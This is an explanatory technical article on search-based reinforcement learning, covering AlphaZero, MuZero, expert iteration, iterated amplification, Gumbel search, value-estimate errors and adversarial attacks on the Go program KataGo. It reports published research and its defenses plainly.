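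In the preprint's chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 at one minute per move. Stockfish had 64 processor threads but only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already searched. The journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported a longer match with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on the same number of processor cores as in the computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves. In shogi, it won 91.2 percent of games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In Go, it won 61 percent against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

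Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, with 5,000 of Google's TPU chips generating the games in parallel. Generating the games on a single chip would have taken about five years for chess and 178 years for Go. Silver and colleagues repeated the training and reached similar strength each time.

AlphaZero still needed the rules of the game to work out which position follows each move in its search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the rules with a network. One part of the network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third part computes the policy and value estimate from a hidden state. The search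 uses these predictions to look ahead without running the game itself. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root of the search tree, and a path in the tree can continue past the end of the game.

To train, MuZero starts from a stored position and feeds its model the next five actions from the recorded game. At each step, the loss compares the predicted policy with the search's visit distribution at that position, and the predicted value and reward with their own targets. The hidden state only has to support accurate predictions, so it need not resemble a board.

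MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 percent of a human tester's, compared with 1,921 percent for R2D2, the best earlier program. R2D2 learned without search and trained on almost twice as much experience.

A version of MuZero called Reanalyze searched positions from old games again with the latest network. This gave the policy fresh training targets without the new games that a policy gradient would have needed. With only 200 million frames of experience per Atari game, Reanalyze reached a median human-normalized score of 731 percent, compared with 431 percent for the best earlier program with the same amount.

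Schrittwieser and colleagues also compared training on search results with Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the future reward from each action. With the same network size and amount of training, Q-learning improved more slowly on the Atari game Ms. Pacman and ended with a much lower score. The researchers suspect that the search gives a stronger learning signal, but they ran this comparison on only one game.

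### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it *expert iteration*. They describe it as repeated imitation learning, in which a slow expert (the tree search) chooses moves and a fast apprentice (the network) learns to imitate them. The improved apprentice then guides the expert's next searches, so the expert improves too. In ordinary imitation learning, the expert stays fixed and the apprentice can only reach its level.

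They tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They used a 9-by-9 board and 10,000 simulations per move.

Their first experiment compared two training targets. One network learned from the search's chosen move alone, as Guo and colleagues' had, and another learned from the full distribution of visits. Suppose a search gives one move 5,000 visits and another 4,900. If the target is the chosen move, a network that prefers the second move has a large loss, although the two moves are almost equally good. If the target is the visit distribution, the loss is small, and training can concentrate on positions where the choice matters.

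After training on 100,000 moves, the network trained on the chosen move mispredicted the search's choice in 47.0 percent of positions, and the network trained on the visit distribution did so in 47.7 percent. The second network was still stronger by 50 Elo points, with a margin of 13, so it would win about 57 percent of games between them. After training on three more batches of 100,000 moves, it gained another 120 points and, without searching, played about as well as the search it was imitating, winning 87 of their 162 games.

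Adding this network to the search produced a much stronger expert. It won 97 percent of games against the plain search, although the network halved the search's speed. With twice as many simulations, the plain search won only 56 percent of games against its original version.

Anthony and colleagues then compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, starting both from the same trained network and using no value network. Over five runs each, expert iteration learned stronger policies faster and improved steadily. They argue that REINFORCE can learn plans that work only against its current opponent, while search explores several replies to each move. However, they measured training time by the number of network evaluations, which leaves out the random rollouts in the search, so the comparison somewhat understates how much computation expert iteration used.

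Anthony and colleagues' final program, which also had a value network, started from the rules alone. It won 75.3 percent of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3 percent when MoHex ran 100,000. A newer MoHex was about 250 Elo points stronger than version 1.0 on a larger board, but they had no copy to test against. They estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training, so the method also worked at small scale, at least on a small board.

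Anthony and colleagues identify two limits on how fast the loop can improve. One is how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice, and the other is how closely the new apprentice can match the expert.

### Amplification without a final score

In October 2017, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the AlphaGo Zero loop as *amplification* followed by *distillation*. The search amplifies the network by running it many times to reach a better decision, and training distills that decision into a network that can make it in one step. He saw the loop as a possible model for alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend.

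Many real tasks have no clear measure of success. Training on an easily measured substitute can lead to bad behavior, and people can't judge the work directly when the task is too complicated for them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei) proposes *iterated amplification*, which builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. For example, to check whether a long report supports its conclusions, several copies of a model could each check one chapter, and another copy could combine their findings. Training would then teach the model to give the combined answer directly, and copies of the improved model could take on harder questions.

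Christiano hoped that a system with roughly the right aims could think for longer and become more capable without losing those aims. He did not propose using tree search for this, and he thought that using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the loop works in Go because the rules determine who won. If a search leads to bad moves, the program loses games, and its value estimates change accordingly. He imagined a Go network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to reproduce the first one's state after 100 steps, runs the second network for longer, and repeats the process. If the original network does not keep improving with more steps, the process stalls, and without game results nothing in the training can detect this.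 Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a serious limit because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time to work.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a large system made of well-meaning parts would itself be well-meaning. If each person in an organization handles one small piece and nobody understands the whole, their good intentions cannot affect the result. He asked how people who could each learn only some algebra in a day could together invent an advanced method of training neural networks. He worried that imperfect copies of people would lose the qualities that made the originals trustworthy.

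Christiano replied that his argument did not assume good parts always make a good whole. He wanted to start with weak systems that were not pursuing harmful aims, combine them in ways that did not introduce such aims, and repeat the process. He agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, and planned to have a stronger system inspect the reasoning of the one in training. He thought he and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether difficult thinking can be divided into small pieces, and hoped to settle this with experiments on simple tasks where they expected different results.

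## When a search result is guaranteed to beat the policy

Training on search results helps only if the search chooses better moves than the policy would alone. The *policy improvement theorem*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives a condition under which a new policy cannot be worse than the old one. AlphaZero's visit counts can fail to meet this condition with few simulations, and researchers have since redesigned the search to meet it.

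### The policy improvement theorem

Let Q(s, a) be the average result of playing action a in state s and then following the old policy p to the end. Suppose that in every state a new policy p′ satisfies

Σ_a p′(a | s) · Q(s, a) ≥ Σ_a p(a | s) · Q(s, a)

The value of every state under a new policy p′ is at least as high as under the old policy p if, in every state, choosing one action with p′ and all later actions with p is at least as good as following p throughout. The guarantee holds when p′ chooses every action, although the condition only tests it for one.

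If a player uses p′ for one move and then returns to p, the condition guarantees that the average result is at least as good as with p alone. The condition also holds in the next state, so using p′ for a second move cannot lower the average either. The same argument applies to every later move, so using p′ throughout is at least as good on average as using p.

One way to meet the condition is to multiply each action's probability by a positive weight w(a) that is never smaller for an action with a higher value, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The expected value changes by

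Σ_a Σ_b p(a) · p(b) · (w(a) − w(b)) · (Q(a) − Q(b)) / (2 · Σ_a p(a) · w(a))

For any pair of actions, the two differences never have opposite signs, so the sum has no negative terms. In the earlier three-move example, the policy gave 60, 30 and 10 percent to moves worth 0.1, 0.5 and 0.0. Weighting these probabilities by e^(2Q) changes them to about 44.5, 49.5 and 6 percent, which raises the expected value from 0.21 to 0.29.

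A better policy may still be far from the best one. In *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, Frankston and Howard (2026) describe a one-player game in which going left ends the game with a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, between a reward of −3 and a reward of 2. If the policy picks each option half the time, going right is worth −0.5, so reweighting the first choice by these values favors left. A search that also improves the second choice finds that going right is worth almost 2.

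Tree search works in this second way because its simulations favor good moves at every level. The averages it collects therefore reflect better play than the old policy's, whereas the theorem uses the old policy's values. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) prove in *Twice-Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* that shifting probability toward actions with higher values under an improved policy still gives an improvement, as long as those values are exact.

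### How visit counts can fail

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which search does worse than the policy. A policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to moves A, B and C, whose true values are 0, 0 and 1. The policy earns 0.2 on average. A search that tries only the two most likely moves and plays the better of them earns 0, even though both of its evaluations are correct.

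The same thing happens with PUCT, AlphaZero's selection rule. With an exploration constant of 1, and the position's count starting at 1 as before, the first four simulations visit A, B, A and C, in that order. Choosing moves in proportion to the visit counts gives an expected reward of 0 after one, two or three simulations, and 0.25 after four. Training the policy on the counts after three simulations lowers C's prior, so the next search may take even longer to find C.

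The random noise at the root sometimes leads the search to try C, but Danihelka and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee an improvement, because it can also make an already optimal policy worse. These problems matter little when there are many simulations for each legal move, and they say AlphaZero works well in that case. Full-board Go has 362 actions, counting the pass, so a search of a few dozen simulations leaves most of them untried.

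### The optimization behind the visit counts

The link between PUCT and a penalty for departing from the prior, mentioned earlier, explains both why visit counts usually work and why they fail in short searches. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that the counts approximate the probabilities y that maximize

Σ_a y(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ_a p(a) · log(p(a) / y(a)), with λ = c · √N / (k + N)

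Here N is the number of simulations, k is the number of actions and c is PUCT's exploration constant. The second sum is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when y equals the prior p. It grows without limit as y(a) approaches 0 for any action that the prior allows. As its weight λ shrinks, the solution depends more and more on the values. The solution is

y(a) = λ · p(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is larger than every Q(a) and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor λ / (α − Q(a)) is larger for actions with higher values, so this is a reweighting of the kind described above. If the values are exact, it cannot be worse than the policy, however few simulations the search has run. It also never gives an action zero probability unless the prior does.

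Frankston and Howard interpret the solution as making the PUCT scores of all actions essentially equal. Each visit lowers the bonus of the highest-scoring action, so the scores move closer together during the search. In the earlier example with eight simulations, the exact solution would make all three scores about 0.62.

Grill and colleagues prove that each simulation goes to an action whose share of visits is no larger than its share in the exact solution. They add one visit to each action's count to avoid dividing by zero. If the solution stayed fixed during the search, each action's share of visits would be within (k − 1) / (k + N) of its share in the solution, where k is the number of actions and N is the number of simulations. For an Atari game with 18 actions, this limit is 0.02 after 800 simulations, 0.25 after 50 and 0.74 after five, which barely constrains the shares.

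Short searches also give coarse probabilities, since five visits only allow steps of 20 percent. And when the search finds a very good continuation to a move, the move's average value changes at once, but its share of the visits catches up only after many more simulations.

Grill and colleagues therefore computed the exact solution and used it instead of the visit counts to act, to choose moves inside the tree and to set the training target. They tested this on a scaled-down MuZero, with settings tuned for the original version on the Atari game Ms. Pacman. With five simulations per move, the new version learned much faster on that game and reached a much higher score. From about 24 simulations, the two versions performed similarly.

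They also tested each change separately. At five simulations, most of the gain came from the new training target. At 50, the new target made no noticeable difference, as the theory predicts. Most of the remaining gain came from using the exact solution to choose moves inside the tree, where deep positions have few visits even in a long search.

### Gumbel search

The exact solution still needs a value for every action, but a short search evaluates only a few. Danihelka and colleagues designed a search that is guaranteed to improve on the policy even with fewer simulations than there are actions, provided that its values for the actions it tries are correct.

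It begins with the *Gumbel-top-k trick*. The program draws a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution for each action and adds it to the action's logit. The action with the highest total is a random sample from the policy. Taking the k highest totals gives the search k different actions, sampled without replacement.

After evaluating these actions, the program plays the one with the highest

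g(a) + logit(a) + σ(Q(a))

where σ is any increasing function. The random numbers must be the same ones as before. Without the last term, the program would play the action with the highest g(a) + logit(a), and would therefore earn the policy's average. Adding σ(Q(a)) can change the choice only to an action with an equal or higher value. This holds for every draw of the random numbers, so it also holds on average.

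In the counterexample, a sample of two moves includes C about 49 percent of the time. If σ gives the values enough weight, the program plays C whenever C is in the sample and earns about 0.49 on average, compared with 0.2 for the policy and 0 for the search that tries the two most likely moves.

In practice, evaluations are noisy, so a program that can run more simulations should visit its sampled actions several times. PUCT is based on methods for keeping the average reward high during the trials, but at the root of a search only the final choice matters. Danihelka and colleagues therefore use *sequential halving* there. With 200 simulations and 16 sampled actions, the search has four rounds of 50 simulations. It visits all 16 actions about three times each, discards the half with the lowest totals, visits the remaining eight about six times each, and continues until it has compared the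 last two. They define σ(Q) as (50 + the highest visit count) · Q, so the values gain weight relative to the priors as the visit count grows.

For training, the program could simply use the chosen action as the target. Danihelka and colleagues extract more information by building a target for every action, including those the search never visited. They give each unvisited action the policy's average value in that position, and call the result *completed* values. The target is

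p′ = softmax(logits + σ(completed values))

where softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. This target is also a guaranteed improvement when the values are exact. A visited action that is better than the policy's average is also better than the average of the other actions, so moving probability to it from the others raises the expected value. The same argument works in reverse for an action that is worse than average.

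Suppose the policy again gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but their values are 0, 0.1 and 1. The first two simulations go to A and B, and the possible targets are then very different. The third row uses Grill and colleagues' formula with c = 1. Because C is unvisited, it gets the lowest value found so far, as in their search. In the last row, σ multiplies the values by 10.

| Policy or training target | A | B | C | Expected value |
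|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before the search | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.23 |
| Visit counts | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Exact solution, with C valued at 0 | 44% | 38% | 18% | 0.21 |
| Completed values, with C valued at 0.23 | 15% | 25% | 60% | 0.63 |

The last target raises C's probability although the search never tried it. A and B are both worse than the policy's average, so C must be better. This reasoning depends on knowing the average, which a real program has to estimate. If its value network overrates the position, training raises the probability of untried moves without justification. Danihelka and colleagues got better results by combining the network's estimate with the values of the visited actions than by using the estimate alone.

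"Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel" describes programs trained on 9-by-9 Go with between 2 and 200 simulations per move and all tested with 800. MuZero failed to learn with 16 simulations or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. On Ms. Pacman, MuZero failed with four or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero learned with two. With 18 or fewer simulations on Atari, Gumbel MuZero visited each sampled action only once and did no halving, so its gain in those runs can't have come from sequential halving.

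With 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero on full-board Go, and Gumbel AlphaZero performed about as well as AlphaZero in chess. The main benefit is therefore that training takes less compute, because a program can learn from searches that would have been too short before. The 9-by-9 results come from only two training runs per setting, but the difference between learning and not learning is unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers have since applied Gumbel search to text.

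### Faster ways to improve the policy

A standard tree search runs its simulations one at a time because each result affects where the next one goes. Graphics processors work best on large batches, so they are idle for much of a single search. Two methods from 2026 gain speed by making simulations depend less on earlier results.

Frankston and Howard's RMCTS divides its simulations among the branches in advance, according to the policy's probabilities, so it can evaluate all positions at the same depth in one batch. It then works back from the leaves, computing Grill and colleagues' exact solution at each position and using it to average the values below. In the left-or-right game above, with 1,003 simulations, RMCTS estimates the value of going right at 1.98 and gives that move a probability of 98.4 percent.

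On a desktop computer, a search of 1,024 simulations from one Othello position took 8.9 milliseconds, compared with 390 for the standard search. During training, programs search many games at once, so they can fill larger batches. With 64 positions and 256 simulations each, the search was 4.7 times as fast as the standard one.

RMCTS was slightly weaker for the same number of simulations, probably because it cannot shift simulations to promising moves. In 64 games of Othello, it lost by an average of four discs when both sides used 256 simulations. With 512 simulations against 256, it won by 7.2 discs and took 178 milliseconds per game, compared with 2.3 seconds. Frankston and Howard report that networks trained with RMCTS reached the same quality in about a third of the time. They used small networks and three fairly small games (Othello, Connect-4 and Dots-and-Boxes), so a fixed division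 of simulations may weaken play more in a game like Go, which has more moves that the policy could wrongly rate low.

Oren and colleagues started from *sequential Monte Carlo*, which follows a fixed number of paths, called particles, in parallel. At each step, every particle samples an action from the policy and receives a weight, which is higher if an improved policy would choose that action more often. The program copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones. It stores only the particles, not a tree.

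After enough rounds of copying, all the particles may descend from the same first action. Searching deeper can't then change the choice at the root, and the training target puts all its probability on that action. The new method, Twice Sequential Monte Carlo Tree Search, keeps a running average of the values found for each first action, so it retains information about actions that have lost all their particles. It also uses sequential halving at the root, dividing the particles among fewer actions each round.

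Oren and colleagues tested the programs on puzzles and games, such as Rubik's Cube and Snake, and on simulated robots. They trained each program 20 times per task and allowed it to evaluate 24 states per search. The new method matched or beat Gumbel AlphaZero and earlier particle methods on every task except Rubik's Cube, where it only caught up with Gumbel AlphaZero by the end of training. It also improved with deeper search, while the basic particle method got worse. The searches were very short and the tests did not include Go or chess, so the results don't establish which method is better with the hundreds of simulations that AlphaZero used.

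A program may not need a deep search to improve its policy. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) trained a policy with a similar penalty for departing from the old one, and had it learn a model of the game as an additional task. The resulting program matched MuZero's Atari scores while choosing its moves directly from the policy network.

### What the guarantees require

All of these proofs assume exact values. If a value estimate overrates a bad move, the same formulas move probability toward it, and the expected result can fall. Oren and colleagues' proof for the particle method also assumes a true model of the environment and infinitely many particles. Limiting how far the policy moves partly protects against bad estimates. Gumbel MuZero did worse on the Atari game Beam Rider, where the screen does not show everything that matters, when Danihelka and colleagues weighted the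 values so heavily that the priors had little effect.

The formulas also require a list of all possible actions, which exists for Go moves but not for the forces in a robot's joints. Grill and colleagues allowed five settings for each of six joints in a simulated running robot, which gives 15,625 combinations. To keep the problem manageable, they had the policy network treat the joints separately. In 2021, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues proposed in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* to evaluate and improve the policy on a small sample of actions instead. Such a search can still find the best action in its sample, but it doesn't evaluate better actions outside the sample. A language model has a fixed list of tokens, but the sentences it might write as its next reasoning step are too numerous to list.

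Even a perfect target improves the policy only if the network can learn it. The theorem treats each state separately, but the network uses the same weights for all of them. The program also trains only on positions that come up in its games.

In self-play, the opponent changes too, and a policy that beats its predecessor may still lose to some other opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper is the best reply to someone who plays rock slightly too often, but it loses to scissors every time.

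## How value networks are trained, and what search does with their errors

The guarantees above assume exact values, but a program has only a network's predictions. The accuracy of these predictions depends on what the network learns from, and the way the search combines them affects how much their errors harm the result.

### The target for each position

AlphaGo Zero's target is the final result of the game. It doesn't depend on any other estimate, so its average over many games approaches the position's true value when the program plays itself. A single result is very noisy, though. If the player to move wins 60 percent of the time, the position's value is 0.2, but every target is +1 or −1. A network that correctly predicts 0.2 still has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 1.2² = 0.96, while one that predicts an even game, or 0, has an error of 1. Because this difference is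 small compared with the noise, training takes a large number of games.

Which program plays the training games also matters. For the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, DeepMind used games that the policy network played against itself without search. For the version that beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind used fast games played by AlphaGo itself. It repeated this procedure several times, which Silver and colleagues call an initial step towards AlphaGo Zero.

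Atari games can go on for a long time, and the player scores points along the way. MuZero therefore doesn't wait for the end. It adds up the rewards of the next n steps and uses its own search to estimate the rest, which is known as *bootstrapping*. Schrittwieser and colleagues define the target for step t as

z_t = u_{t+1} + γ · u_{t+2} + … + γ^(n−1) · u_{t+n} + γ^n · ν_{t+n}

Here u is the reward at each step, ν is the value the search found n steps later, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. With rewards of 0, 1 and 0, a discount of 0.9 and a search value of 5 after the third step, the target is 0.9 + 0.729 × 5, or about 4.5.

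A bootstrapped target leaves out the randomness after step n, so it is less noisy than the final score. But if the search overrates the later position by 1 point, the target in this example is 0.73 points too high, and the network learns part of its own error. In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero trains on the final result instead, as AlphaZero does.

### Many positions with one result

The 2016 AlphaGo had a different problem. DeepMind first trained its value network on every position from complete human games, and the network overfit. Successive positions differ by only one stone, and all the positions in a game have the same result as their target. The network could therefore memorize the results of individual games without learning what made a position good. Silver and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones.

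They solved this by having the policy network play 30 million games against itself and taking one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. Part of the drop in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 may have come from the self-play games being easier to predict, since the two errors were measured on different kinds of games. The gap between training and test error is better evidence of the improvement, and it shrank from 0.18 to 0.008.

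The resulting network predicted the outcomes of human expert games more accurately than the average of 100 fast rollouts. A single evaluation by the network was nearly as accurate as rollouts played by the much stronger policy network, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

AlphaGo Zero went back to training on many positions per game, about 290 on average in its three-day run. New games replaced old ones, which probably left the network less time to memorize each one. When Silver and colleagues trained the same design on a fixed set of human games, they multiplied the value error by 0.01 in the loss. They report that this low weight, together with the shared policy and value network, prevented the overfitting.

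### The architecture test

The earlier figures of about 600 Elo points each for residual layers and the shared network come from a test of four networks. DeepMind tried the old convolutional layers and the new residual ones, each with separate and with shared policy and value networks. All four learned from the same set of games, which AlphaGo Zero had played after 72 hours of training, and then played using AlphaGo Zero's search at five seconds per move. Because the data was fixed, none of the gain came from a better network generating better games. Together, the two changes are worth about 1,200 points, or roughly a thousand wins per loss.

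Residual layers improved predictions of both moves and results. Sharing one network between policy and value improved only the predictions of results, yet it increased playing strength by about as much. This fits the idea that search can recover from a slightly worse policy more easily than from worse evaluations, although part of the gain came from the shared network's speed.

### Averaging errors and selecting them

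The search averages the evaluations in the subtree below a move, so independent errors partly cancel. If each error has standard deviation s, the error in the mean of n evaluations has standard deviation s/√n, which is s/10 for a hundred evaluations.

Choosing a move has the opposite effect. Suppose ten moves are equally good, and the network evaluates each one once. The move with the highest evaluation is the one with the luckiest error, so its value is almost certainly too high. For m moves with independent, normally distributed errors, the expected overestimate is s times

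∫ x · m · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x standard deviations. This comes to about 0.56 s for two moves, 1.54 s for ten and 2.5 s for a hundred. With s = 0.1, the best-looking of ten moves appears about 0.15 better than it is, which amounts to nearly 8 percentage points in the chance of winning.

If the moves are equally good, the program loses nothing by picking the one it overestimates most, although it then overestimates its position. If they differ, it can pick a worse move. When one move is better than the other nine by one standard deviation of the error, it gets the highest evaluation only about 34 percent of the time. The same selection effect occurs when a program ranks a language model's unfinished answers by a learned value estimate, and it is one reason accuracy on text problems can fall with more search.

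A tree search reduces this bias because it keeps simulating the moves it rates highly. An overrated move gets more simulations, and if their errors are independent, its average comes back down. An underrated move gets few further simulations, so its average can stay too low for a long time.

All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose every evaluation below a move has two errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. One is independent between positions, and the other is the same throughout the subtree. The total error of one evaluation has a standard deviation of 0.141. Averaging 100 evaluations lowers it to 0.1005, and averaging a million lowers it only to about 0.1, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error.

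A learned model of the game can be another source of shared errors, because a wrong prediction early in a path affects everything after it. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero kept improving at Go as its search time increased to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as its searches in training. In Atari games, it improved only slightly with more search and leveled off at around 100 simulations. The researchers suggest that its model may have been less accurate on Atari.

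### When more search leads to worse decisions

In the early 1980s, researchers found artificial games in which a deeper minimax search chose worse moves. They called this *lookahead pathology*. Later work found it mainly in games where each position has many moves, neighboring positions often have unrelated values, and the evaluation function can return only a few different numbers. It was rare in real games but occurred in some parts of chess.

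In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) asked whether UCT, the version of MCTS without a policy network, could have the same problem. They invented a family of games in which every position is a win for one side or the other. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each of the other moves loses it with a probability called the critical rate. At a rate of 0, no move is a mistake. At a rate of 1, only one move in each winning position is correct.

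Averaging can go wrong even when a program evaluates every position perfectly. Suppose such a program is winning, with a critical rate of 1 and two moves per position, so one of its moves wins and the other loses. It searches every position below both moves to the same depth. The table counts the positions that are wins for the program.

| Moves after the first | Positions in each subtree | Wins after the right move | Wins after the wrong move |
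|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 5 |

The right move leads to one more winning position than the other move at every level, while the number of positions doubles. After ten moves, its subtree contains 11 more wins than the other among 2,047 positions. If the search has filled only part of the deepest level, the positions it has visited there can easily outweigh that lead. A search that looked just one move ahead would have compared a win with a loss and chosen correctly.

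Averaging causes the problem here, since the evaluations are perfect and a minimax search using them would have no difficulty. Most positions in the tree follow from mistakes that a good player would not make, but the average gives every position equal weight. UCT normally avoids this by sending most simulations to the better moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that it fails when the exploration constant is so large that it searches all moves about equally. Their proof needs a constant of at least √(N³ / (2 log N)) for N simulations, which is about 330 for only 100 simulations and far above any practical setting.

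In experiments, Nguyen and Ramanujan found the problem at much smaller exploration constants. They generated 500 games for each setting and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations. They now used imperfect evaluations, drawn at random from the scores that the chess program Stockfish gives to winning and losing positions. At a critical rate of 1, more search eventually made UCT's choices worse with every exploration constant, number of moves per position and type of evaluation in their main results. At 0.9, this happened mostly with many moves per position and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax search had the same problem, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

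Nguyen and Ramanujan also found high critical rates in chess. They used deep Stockfish searches to judge who was winning, and estimated a rate above 0.9 in 40 to 50 percent of the positions they sampled. But their artificial games differ from chess in ways that make the pathology more likely. In the artificial games, the critical rate stays the same throughout, and the random evaluations of neighboring positions are unrelated, apart from depending on who is winning. Nguyen and Ramanujan also did not test PUCT with a policy network, which would steer the search away from many of the mistakes that fill the tree. They leave open whether the problem occurs in real applications, and recommend measuring a program's decisions at several search budgets before using it.

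### KataGo's blind spot

KataGo, the strongest Go program with publicly available code, had a serious error that search could not remove. It is trained much like AlphaZero, and its policy network alone is about as strong as a top professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary also learned through tree search, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, the adversary used KataGo's policy network to predict the reply. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. As training progressed, Wang and colleagues matched the adversary against stronger versions of KataGo and then against versions that searched more.

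Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary had more points under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained a new adversary.

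The new adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Human players can see that the ring is in danger. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
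| no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo used the rule against early passing in the first two rows but not in the last two. The rule made little difference, since at 4,096 simulations the adversary won 97.3 percent of games against KataGo without it. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 simulations is much stronger than the best humans. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search clearly helped KataGo, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, because each covers only 50 games.

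The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. Its training used about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's, all of it to find one weakness. Two other superhuman programs share that weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

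Even a large amount of search helped little because the ring stays on the board in nearly every continuation, so the network makes the same mistake at nearly every leaf. An estimated 99 percent chance of winning corresponds to a value of 0.98. If the ring can no longer be saved, the true value is close to −1, and averaging a million such estimates removes almost none of the error. To correct it, the search has to reach positions where the network's evaluation reflects the danger, often just before the capture. If each position had five plausible moves, ten million simulations could fill a tree only about ten moves deep. PUCT searches much deeper along the lines it favors, but it is unlikely to favor the adversary's attack while the network evaluates that attack as harmless.

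### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used just 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing rings.

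Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's main developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local test of whether a group is safe that fails on large rings.

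| Defense | New attack | KataGo-style program's simulations | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
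| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

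The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won only 4 percent of games when its opponent used 4,096 simulations. After each round of the alternating defense, KataGo also usually beat every earlier adversary when it used at least 16 simulations. But the ring attacks that defeated it differed mainly in the ring's size and location and in the stones inside it. Human players find these variants about equally easy to handle, so the network had apparently learned to recognize particular rings instead of the general danger.

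The transformer result makes convolutional layers an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely one, because the program only meets an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots. If neither copy can attack a ring effectively, the player who owns it usually keeps it, so the value targets could reinforce the network's mistaken estimate that rings are safe. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding new attacks with less computation so that a program can learn from more of them. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

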